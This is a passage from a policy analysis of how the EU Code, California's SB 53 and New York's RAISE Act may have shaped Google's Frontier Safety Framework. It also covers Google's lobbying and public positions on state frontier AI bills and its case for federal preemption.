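Ready-made text was available for much of this. In November 2025, five months before version 3.1, METR (2025) updated its sample framework and released it for anyone to copy. The sample draws on both SB 53 and the Code, though METR warned that it might not fully comply and was not what METR would recommend without the legal requirements. Google's text does not follow the sample closely. Google evidently wrote with the rules in mind but did not go through them one by one, unless it put the missing parts in the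 version it gave the AI Office.

### How strong the evidence is for each change

| Change | Likely legal source | Strength of the evidence | Best other explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly check of the framework and of Google's adherence (3.0) | Code | Very strong | Google may have suggested the wording to the drafters |
| Written rules for accepting risk (3.0) | Code | Strong | The promises made in Seoul |
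| Harmful manipulation (3.0) | Code | Fairly strong | Google's own research |
| Safety cases for internal use in AI research (3.0) | Code, which covers a company's own use | Weak | Google had announced work on a broader approach to this risk in version 2.0 |
| "Substantial modification" test (3.1) | SB 53 and Code | Strong | A wish to avoid unnecessary tests |
| Governance section (3.1) | SB 53 and Code | Strong | Criticism from outside researchers |
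| Level 2+ security (3.1) | Code, possibly SB 53 | Fairly strong | Growing concern about insiders |
| Acceptance rule for misalignment (3.1) | Code | Moderate | More capable models |
| "Reviewed" instead of "updated" (3.1) | SB 53 | Moderate | Ordinary editing |
| CBRN TCL (3.1) | None clearly | Weak | Better risk management |
| Inherent and residual risk (3.1) | None clearly | Weak | Standard corporate practice |

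SB 53 does not seem to explain the CBRN TCL. The TCL could help with SB 53 by covering attacks that kill more than 50 people but fall below Google's idea of severe harm. But if that had been its purpose, Google would have needed a similar level for cyberattacks, where SB 53's $1 billion threshold raises the same problem. Neither the Code nor SB 53 requires a lower level for CBRN alone.

The Code almost certainly shaped version 3.0, and both the Code and SB 53 probably shaped parts of version 3.1. The evidence is strongest for procedures and definitions, where the wording can be compared directly. It is weaker for the thresholds, which Google mostly designed in its own way and sometimes made harder to measure.

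Google's next revision could show more clearly whether the laws are causing changes to the framework. No version has included a detailed description of how Google handles incidents. If Google adds one around 1 January 2027, when New York's law takes effect, the law would be a more likely explanation than research findings or a more capable model.

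## Google's positions on state frontier AI bills

Google and its allies had a chance to shape the state laws before those laws could affect Google's framework. The evidence of how Google used that chance comes from its own statements, trade association letters, and lobbying disclosures. A trade association's letter doesn't prove that Google agrees with everything in it. A disclosure shows that Google paid people to lobby on a bill, but often not what it wanted them to seek.

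Google may work against a bill even when it has taken no public position on it. In 2025, Google emailed small business owners asking them to sign a petition against a California browser privacy bill, according to The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill, officially* (2025). Google had taken no public position on the bill, and the petition carried the name of a group that Google helps fund. The bill's author learned of the emails from a reporter.

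By September 2025 Google had registered to lobby on 17 California bills that year but had publicly stated a position on only one, about online age verification. It had spent nearly $700,000 on lobbying in the state, according to The Markup. It also reported paying almost $100,000 to the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and $2,500 to TechNet, a technology trade association. These payments link Google more clearly to CalChamber and TechNet than to the other groups that fought the AI bills.

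| Bill | Google in its own name | Trade associations | Lobbying disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Opposed | CalChamber, TechNet, CCIA and others opposed | Google spent more in 2024 than in the previous 20 years combined, partly against AI regulation |
| California SB 53, signed in 2025 | No public position | CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA opposed it unless amended | Payments to CalChamber and TechNet, not tied to this bill |
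| New York RAISE Act, signed in 2025 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Illinois SB 315, California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

"Unconfirmed" does not imply that Google was neutral or said nothing.

### SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. The main duties, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described them that June, were:

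- **Before training:** adopt a written safety protocol, protect the model against theft and misuse, and be able to shut down the model and every copy under the developer's control.
- **Before use or release:** assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure costing $500 million, and add reasonable safeguards. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.
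- **From 2028:** obtain a certificate of compliance from an accredited outside auditor.

The Attorney General could sue over harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of developing the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. The maximum for a first violation was therefore at least $10 million even for the cheapest model covered, ten times the limit in SB 53.

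Google opposed the bill openly. In June 2024 Alice Friend, its head of AI and emerging technology policy, wrote to Assembly members and the governor's administration. She argued that the bill would undercut innovation without substantially addressing known risks, according to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), a reposted newsletter. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes Google's claim that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". Google declined to comment on the bill's whistleblower protections.

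These remarks don't show which duties Google would have accepted. The trade associations were more specific. CalChamber objected that developers would have to build shutdown controls into their models and take responsibility for uses they could not control, which would discourage them from releasing models openly. The committee responded by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls.

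SIIA, a software industry group, published a coalition letter against an early version of the bill (SIIA, 2024). The coalition objected that a model could count as hazardous because of abilities it gained only after outside experts had modified it. In August, CCIA published a letter criticizing rules that would have required cloud providers to check certain customers and be able to shut down their computing (CCIA, 2024). Google sells cloud computing, so those rules would have affected a second part of its business.

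Wiener amended the bill in August 2024 following suggestions from Anthropic, according to Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor*. The coalition still opposed the bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies (California Governor's Office, 2024). He objected mainly that the bill left out smaller models that might be just as dangerous and applied strict standards to large models even when they performed basic functions. He also said California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His concern about innovation resembled Google's, but nothing in the message shows that Google's letters influenced his decision.

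### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener based SB 53 on their report. By July 2025, Wiener had already dropped SB 1047's most contested duties. For example, a developer would only have to disclose whether it could shut down a model. The bill became even weaker after that, and the table compares the July version, including changes proposed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), with the final law.

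| Point | July 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold for the full duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Detail in the framework | "Specific detail" | How the developer "approaches" each topic |
| Cyberattacks that count towards catastrophic risk | Those a model conducts or assists | Mainly those a model conducts without meaningful human oversight |
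| Theft of model weights | Always a reportable incident | Reportable only if it leads to death, injury or catastrophe |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Confidential summaries for OES |
| Casualties needed for a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 |

The last change made the law stricter. The change on cyberattacks moved the law away from Google's own framework, which covers the help a model gives to attackers, as the July version did.

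It is only partly clear who asked for each change. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) attributes most of the cuts to "opposition concerns" without linking them to particular opponents. CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet thanked Wiener in a joint letter for reducing the detail required in frameworks, so they had probably asked for that. They are less likely to have asked for the higher revenue threshold, because they complained in the same letter that the bill overlooked small companies with powerful models.

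Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said the governor's office had also helped to shape the final amendments, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Neither account identifies Google as the source of a particular amendment.

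The three associations did not get everything they wanted. They had asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty and considered a $1 million fine excessive for "a possible paperwork error". They also called the quarterly summaries for OES unnecessary and wanted California to rely on its existing whistleblower law. The final act kept the fine, the summaries and the new whistleblower rules.

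Google took no public position on SB 53 and is not on the committee's list of registered opponents. Of its closest competitors, Anthropic supported the bill, and CalMatters lists OpenAI as an opponent.

### The RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the act's penalties, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, were much higher than those in California's bill. Governor Hochul announced much lower maximum penalties when she signed the act in December. The March 2026 amendments then replaced New York's rules with California's on which developers, harms and incidents the act covers.

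New York adopted some wording that California's legislators had already narrowed to satisfy opponents, including the requirement that a theft of model weights cause injury before a developer has to report it. Companies that had opposed the July version of SB 53 therefore benefited in both states, whether or not they made the same case in New York. Hochul's complaint that the original RAISE Act was too broad and not specific enough resembled the industry's complaints about SB 1047, but the resemblance does not show who persuaded her.

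New York kept its three-day reporting deadline, although CalChamber and its industry partners had objected that even California's 15 days allowed too little flexibility for an investigation.

### Illinois and the 2026 bills in California

By October 2026, Illinois had become the third state with a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Illinois law, SB 315, includes independent audits, which California had dropped from SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic backed two other California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. Google's positions on SB 315, SB 813 and AB 1405 are unconfirmed.

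Google criticised mandatory outside testing in the EU Code before signing it, but has since published the results of independent tests on Gemini 4 Argon. Those tests differ from the kind of audit in the July version of SB 53. An outside evaluator might try to get dangerous help from a model, while an auditor would check whether the company had followed its own safety protocol. A company could welcome testing and resist audits, especially if its protocol left important decisions to unnamed people.

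### The main objections and the replies

#### Liability for other people's misuse

CalChamber argued that liability should fall on the person who intends the harm. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* gives the example of a hacker who writes his own malicious code but asks a chatbot for a professional-sounding email to trick staff at a water treatment plant. The chatbot's developer could hardly tell that the request was part of an attack.

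Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a co-sponsor of SB 1047, replied that the bill would hold AI companies to the same standards as makers of almost any other product. Wiener called it "false and absurd" to claim that developers would go to prison for releasing a model that caused harm.

The email example is a good argument against holding developers liable for every crime that involves their models. It is a weaker argument against a duty to take reasonable precautions, since no reasonable precaution would have stopped that email. Under such a duty, though, companies would still have had to wait for courts to decide what was reasonable. SB 53 mostly avoids the problem because it penalizes developers for breaking their own frameworks or failing to report, not for crimes other people commit.

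#### Computation thresholds

NetChoice (2024), another industry group, objected to SB 1047's cost test because it relied on the "average market price" of cloud computing. Large customers negotiate their own prices, so the average would be hard to establish. A year later, CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet objected more broadly to SB 53. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small developer can build a powerful model, and wanted the law to focus on the model's risk, regardless of who made it.

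Wiener dropped the cost test in SB 53. The committee accepted that computation may not remain the best measure of danger, so the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year. Supporters also see the thresholds as protecting start-ups. Opponents could fairly criticise a poorly chosen threshold, but they could not easily object both that the rules burden small companies and that the rules exempt them.

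#### Compliance costs

CalChamber (2025) warned of a "potentially devastating impact" on the AI industry from high costs and legal uncertainty. The committee had argued in 2024 that SB 1047's requirements were "not onerous", since they applied only to models costing over $100 million and resembled procedures that developers already claimed to follow. Wiener said opponents of California's 2018 privacy law had wrongly predicted that companies would leave the state.

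Cost is a weak objection from Google, which was already paying for a testing programme. The objection is stronger against audits and repeated filings, which would have added work.

#### Trade secrets and security

The three associations feared that criminals or foreign governments could steal the risk summaries that developers send to OES. They also argued that a company should not have to publish a justification whenever it withholds confidential information.

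Wiener had already addressed much of this concern by letting companies redact published documents and by keeping the internal-use assessments secret. Theft is still a risk, but a summary of an assessment is far less useful to a thief than the model or the full test results. The demand to drop justifications for redactions is harder to defend, because readers need those justifications to tell whether a company removed a protected secret or something embarrassing.

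### Did Google oppose what it already claimed to do?

Google had already announced that it would do some of what SB 1047 required, including testing for dangerous abilities, adding safeguards and protecting model weights. By the time it wrote to legislators in June 2024, it had published the first version of its framework and had promised at the Seoul summit to set risk thresholds. Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's safety protocols were similar to frameworks already in use at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic itself.

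But the bill went well beyond Google's framework. Google had not promised to use state-accredited auditors, to be able to shut down every copy of a model it controlled, or to pay penalties linked to a model's cost. It could therefore oppose the bill as a whole without rejecting the duties it had accepted.

Google could also make the stronger argument that taking a precaution voluntarily is different from taking it when the state can punish a company for getting it wrong. If Google tested a model for help with biological weapons, found none and released it, someone might discover a way to get that help a year later. Google would improve the test under a voluntary framework, but under SB 1047, if the model caused harm, the Attorney General could argue that the original test had never provided the "reasonable assurance" the bill required. A company could sincerely want to run the test and still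 oppose that rule, particularly while testing methods were immature.

Anthropic's conduct supports this argument. It had its own framework and favoured some regulation, but before the August amendments it wrote to Wiener asking him to remove or change the bill's "broad pre-harm enforcement", which would have let the state judge a company's precautions before any harm had occurred. After the amendments, Anthropic was much more favourable to the bill.

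Wiener's answer to companies that preferred to rely on voluntary policies was that nobody knew who would run the companies in five years or what pressure for profit they would face. Google's later revisions support his argument to some extent. Within a year of the veto, Google had dropped the framework's clause about putting a model on hold, and no law had required it to keep the clause or explain the change.

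SB 53 was a better test of Google's consistency because it lacked most of what Google could reasonably have objected to in SB 1047. Its central duty was to publish a framework and follow it. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presents the bill as turning voluntary commitments by Google and others into law, and Encode AI described it the same way. Even the associations that Google paid had remaining objections mainly to the bill's scope, penalties, deadlines, confidentiality and whistleblower rules, not to the duty to have a framework.

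Google's opposition to SB 1047 is therefore defensible, although its quoted remarks don't make the best case for it. Its silence on SB 53 is harder to explain if its main objections were to audits, liability and shutdown duties. Google may have had other reasons, such as a preference for federal rules or reluctance to endorse a bill that was still changing. But it didn't publicly support the central duty or criticise the rest, though it could have done both.

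## Google's case for federal law to override state law

Google took no public position on SB 53, but in March 2025, six months before California's governor signed the act, it asked the Trump administration to support "federal preemption of state-level laws that affect frontier AI models". It made the request in Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), its submission to a consultation on a national AI Action Plan.

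### What preemption means

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. The US Constitution gives a valid federal law priority over a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also close a subject to the states. People use the word for several different arrangements:

- **Express ban:** Congress forbids states to regulate a subject, whether or not it regulates the subject itself. A moratorium is a ban with an end date.
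- **Ceiling:** Congress sets its own standard, and states may not add to it.
- **Floor:** Congress sets a minimum, and states may be stricter.
- **Implied preemption:** Congress doesn't mention state law, but a court finds that a state rule conflicts with a federal one.
- **Pressure:** the federal government sues states or withholds money in the hope that they will weaken their laws. This isn't preemption unless a court rules for the government.

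A president can't override a state statute by executive order, because an order directs federal officials and is not an act of Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and cut off part of a federal broadband fund to states whose AI laws are "onerous". Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026) says the order also told two White House advisers to draft a national standard for Congress, with exceptions for state rules on matters such as child safety. California can enforce SB 53 until the task force persuades a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law.

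Federal pressure can affect state law without a court ruling. The Justice Department joined a suit by xAI against Colorado's AI law, according to the French news report *L'IA provoque un bras de fer inédit entre Washington et les États* (Clubic, 2026). Colorado replaced that law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled, though the suit may not have been the reason. In July the Federal Trade Commission argued in a proposed policy statement that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's. Neither the task force nor the commission's theory had produced a court decision by late November.

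### Google's argument

In its 2025 submission, Google said that preempting state frontier AI laws was "properly a federal prerogative" and would create a "unified national framework". In a summary of the submission, it described the alternative as "a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules". The patchwork was a prediction, since no state had a frontier AI law at the time and California's governor had vetoed SB 1047 six months earlier.

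Google's tone had softened by June 2026. In its white paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), Google says only that the federal government should "ultimately be the lead jurisdiction" on matters important to national security, and it doesn't use the word "preempt." Google also says it has supported state legislation requiring frontier AI frameworks, without naming a bill. That is hard to reconcile with its public silence on SB 53, though it may have meant a bill in another state or given its support privately.

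Google may now accept some state rules, since a lead jurisdiction can leave room for others. But it hasn't publicly withdrawn its 2025 request, and it still wants a "unified framework" for the leading developers. Its argument, put together from both documents, has four premises: frontier models are national in reach, state rules for them conflict, the conflict is costly, and a federal standard would protect the public well enough. Google doesn't defend the last premise in its 2025 submission, and without that premise the argument is only a case for fewer rules.

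#### National reach

Google trains a Gemini model once and offers it everywhere, so a Californian rule about how to build it also affects people in Ohio, who have no vote in California. The White House gave a similar reason in March 2026, calling AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Trump AI Framework Would Deliver 'Big Tech's Top Policy Priority'*. Google adds that the federal government has intelligence that states lack, which matters when judging, for example, whether a model's answers would help a foreign weapons programme.

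Some opponents of preemption accept much of this argument. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, wants states to keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, but would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. That would leave the risks covered by SB 53 and the RAISE Act to the federal government.

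The premise is sound, but it shows only that Congress may regulate frontier models, not that states should stop regulating them before Congress has acted.

#### Conflict between state rules

Two laws strictly conflict if a company can't obey both, and such conflicts are hard to find among the three state frontier laws. New York adopted California's main definitions. AEI finds that all three states, including Illinois with SB 315, built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state bills with foreign laws and company policies, also finds convergence. Most of the bills that became law were modest and mirrored what the industry already did.

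The remaining differences add work but don't conflict, so Google can satisfy all three states by meeting the strictest version of each duty. If Google reports an incident to New York within 72 hours, it can send California the same facts 12 days before the normal deadline there. An independent audit done for Illinois doesn't break any California rule.

The large number of state AI bills is mostly irrelevant to this debate, because most bills fail and most of those that pass have nothing to do with frontier models. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, cited more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures, according to IBTimes UK's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Urges US Congress to Pass a National AI*. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* cites a survey that found 276 state AI laws enacted from 2023 to 2025, of which only 33 regulated how private businesses develop or use AI.

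Keith reports a better example from Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA. Some state laws require companies to verify users' ages, while other rules restrict the personal data they would need to do it. That could be a real conflict, but it concerns online safety, so a federal law on frontier models wouldn't resolve it.

Google's forecast may still come true. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 Governor Newsom proposed giving California emergency power to shut down AI systems, along with baseline safety standards, mandatory outside oversight and a cap on AI that improves itself. If California ordered Google to switch off a model that a federal agency had cleared, Google would have to withdraw it at least from Californians, and the federal decision would lose much of its effect. State law does not create this conflict today, but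 a few more laws could.

#### Cost

Google gives no figure for the cost of differing state laws in the part of its 2025 submission that asks for preemption. CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

That number can't support Google's argument. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that CCIA, using its own assumptions, expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, most of which have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. It also measures a gain to the federal budget, not what developers spend on compliance.

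Schruers argues that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. This is a poor objection to the California and New York laws, because their main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the cost of a second filing is trivial for Google.

Legal uncertainty is a more serious problem. From January, the attorneys general of California and New York can both sue over the same sentence in Google's framework, and courts in the two states could interpret it differently. A company might respond by delaying a release or making its promises vaguer. Nobody has reliably estimated the effect, which would grow with each state that copied California's law.

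### Whether a federal standard exists

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law setting safety duties for frontier models. It had considered several ways of limiting state law.

| Date | Attempt | Effect on state frontier laws | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium in a budget bill | Blocked, with no comparable federal duties | Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
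| Late 2025 | Preemption through the annual defence bill | Overridden | Failed |
| 20 March 2026 | White House outline for Congress | States could not regulate AI development | No statute |
| 4 June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act | Replaced by federal duties for three years | Led to the FRONTIER Act |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | No "new substantive obligations" in three areas | Not passed |
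| 19 November 2026 | Planned rewrite of the FRONTIER Act | Only weaker state laws give way | No full text published |

The White House outline is the clearest case of preemption without an adequate substitute. States would keep their general fraud laws and control over where companies build data centres, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). But thezvi notes in *The Federal AI Policy Framework* that the outline contains no transparency requirements for frontier developers, and argues that its main purpose is to remove the Californian and New York laws without replacing them.

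The June draft, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, instead borrowed much of California's approach, including its requirement for a published framework and the casualty and damage figures that define catastrophic risk. It added audits every six months and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A single breach lasting ten days could cost a company $10 million, ten times the maximum for one violation in California. But the transparency and audit duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

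The FRONTIER Act kept most of this structure. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50, a legislative tracking site. That would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on such grounds. Companies have reason to want that limit because in June 2026 the government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release.

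Section 9 of the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. "New" is ambiguous. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would survive if it means duties that a state adds after Congress acts, but parts of both could be overridden if it means duties that go beyond the federal ones. The ordinary meaning of the word favours the first reading. However, the sponsors' stated aim is a "uniform national standard" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), which favours the second.

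The politics then moved away from Google's 2025 position. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Trahan began rewriting the bill so that stricter state laws would stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. A federal standard of any kind may be some way off. The current bill lapses when the new Congress meets in January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. With 56 of the 100 Senate seats, Democrats would still need Republican votes to end a filibuster, and Trump could veto the bill.

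Google's fourth premise is therefore false as a description of current law. Whether it is true as a prediction depends on the bill. The FRONTIER Act would require more of Google than California does, but the 2025 moratorium would have imposed no comparable requirements.

### The standards body that Google wants

In the June white paper, Google proposed its own "frontier AI regulatory organization" (FARO), which industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. Each developer would publish and follow a framework, and would confirm to the FARO before a major release that it had done so. Independent auditors would check compliance once a year. The audit resembles the one California dropped from SB 53 in 2025, so Google evidently doesn't object to such audits in principle.

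Google's conditions would make the audits less useful to outsiders. Auditors would work from a standard set of documents, companies could respond to findings and plan corrections before the report became final, and only the FARO would receive it. It is unclear whether Google wants the audits to be compulsory. The paper compares the FARO to bodies that write binding rules, but Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, calls the audits "voluntary".

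Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a similar proposal on 14 July 2026. His model is FINRA, the private, industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, describes it in stages:

1. The body sets benchmarks, and any model that scores high enough counts as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights are public.
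2. Developers voluntarily submit such models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities, including deception.
3. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.
4. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among developers.

The third stage goes well beyond SB 53 and the EU Code, neither of which requires an outside body's approval before a release. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis wanted a board with an independent majority and hoped to have the body running "before year-end". No launch had been reported by early December.

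Companies could start the voluntary stage on their own, but a compulsory test would need a statute. Fortune (2026) reports that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies. This may be overstated, because Google's examples include an electricity reliability body overseen by a different agency. But the bodies Google cites also get their binding powers from Congress.

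Gondwe (2026) points out in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* that the companies would fund the FARO, supply much of its expertise and sit on its board. Google also wants the board to weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race", which could make it harder to delay a risky model. In *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, thezvi collects criticisms of Hassabis's version, including the question of whether it would cover a model that a company uses internally and never releases. SB 53 covers internal use, so replacing it with Hassabis's body could leave such models uncovered. Hassabis doesn't mention state law, and his proposal could operate alongside it.

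### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Google signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

The accord therefore does not preempt any state law, and it could even give California more to enforce. If Google added the promise of an external auditor to its Frontier Safety Framework and then failed to hire one, it would violate SB 53 by breaking its own framework. As long as the promise appears only in the accord, Google can drop it at much less legal risk.

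### The states' reply

Senator Wiener objects most to the federal government telling states to do nothing about AI while doing nothing itself. He called this "absurd" and "outrageous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He doesn't oppose a national rule, and said SB 53 would make a good one.

Fiefia argues that states can test different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. He criticised a three-year preemption clause in the federal proposals because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Clubic reports that 36 state attorneys general have jointly opposed broad preemption.

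Wiener's objection is decisive against a moratorium, which would remove the only American laws written for these risks. It is much weaker against a bill like the FRONTIER Act, which would replace those laws with federal duties. Fiefia's point applies to both. A federal ceiling on state rules would have prevented New York from improving on California's incident deadline, as it did within months.

### How SB 53 already makes room for a federal standard

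California included a way to avoid duplicate incident reports. OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for reporting critical safety incidents are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then tell OES that it will comply through the federal standard. After that, the developer satisfies California's incident-reporting duty by meeting the federal standard and violates SB 53 if it fails to.

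If Congress passed a 15-day reporting rule like the one in the June draft and OES designated it, Google could file one federal report instead of separate federal and state reports. California could still penalise Google for failing to report, and Congress would not have to override state law.

The clause doesn't cover frameworks, transparency reports or the confidential summaries of risks from internal use. The accord is a poor candidate for designation, because press accounts don't suggest that it sets standards for reporting incidents. But California could extend the clause to frameworks, and other states could copy it. That would deal with most of the duplication Google complains about, and states would keep their laws until an equivalent federal law existed.

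### What Google would still have to do

| Form of preemption | State duties | New federal duties |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, lawsuits and funding pressure | All remain unless a court or the state removes them | None for Google |
| Moratorium without a federal standard | SB 53 and the RAISE Act suspended | None |
| Ceiling, as in the June draft | Replaced where the federal law applies | Framework, reports and outside audits |
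| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Uncertain for existing laws; states barred from adding duties in three areas | Similar, plus emergency orders |
| Floor, as in Trahan's rewrite | Stricter rules remain, probably including New York's 72 hours | Similar, with wider incident reporting |
| Federal standard designated under SB 53 | All remain, but one federal report can satisfy California's incident rule | Whatever the designated standard requires |

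The EU duties would remain in every row of the table. Even under a complete moratorium, Google would have to keep a safety framework, test its most capable models and send the AI Office its Model Reports to continue selling those models in Europe under the Code. Preemption would therefore spare Google little safety work. But Google could publish a summary of its framework instead of the full text, and it would face no penalty under American AI law for breaking the promises it made in the framework.
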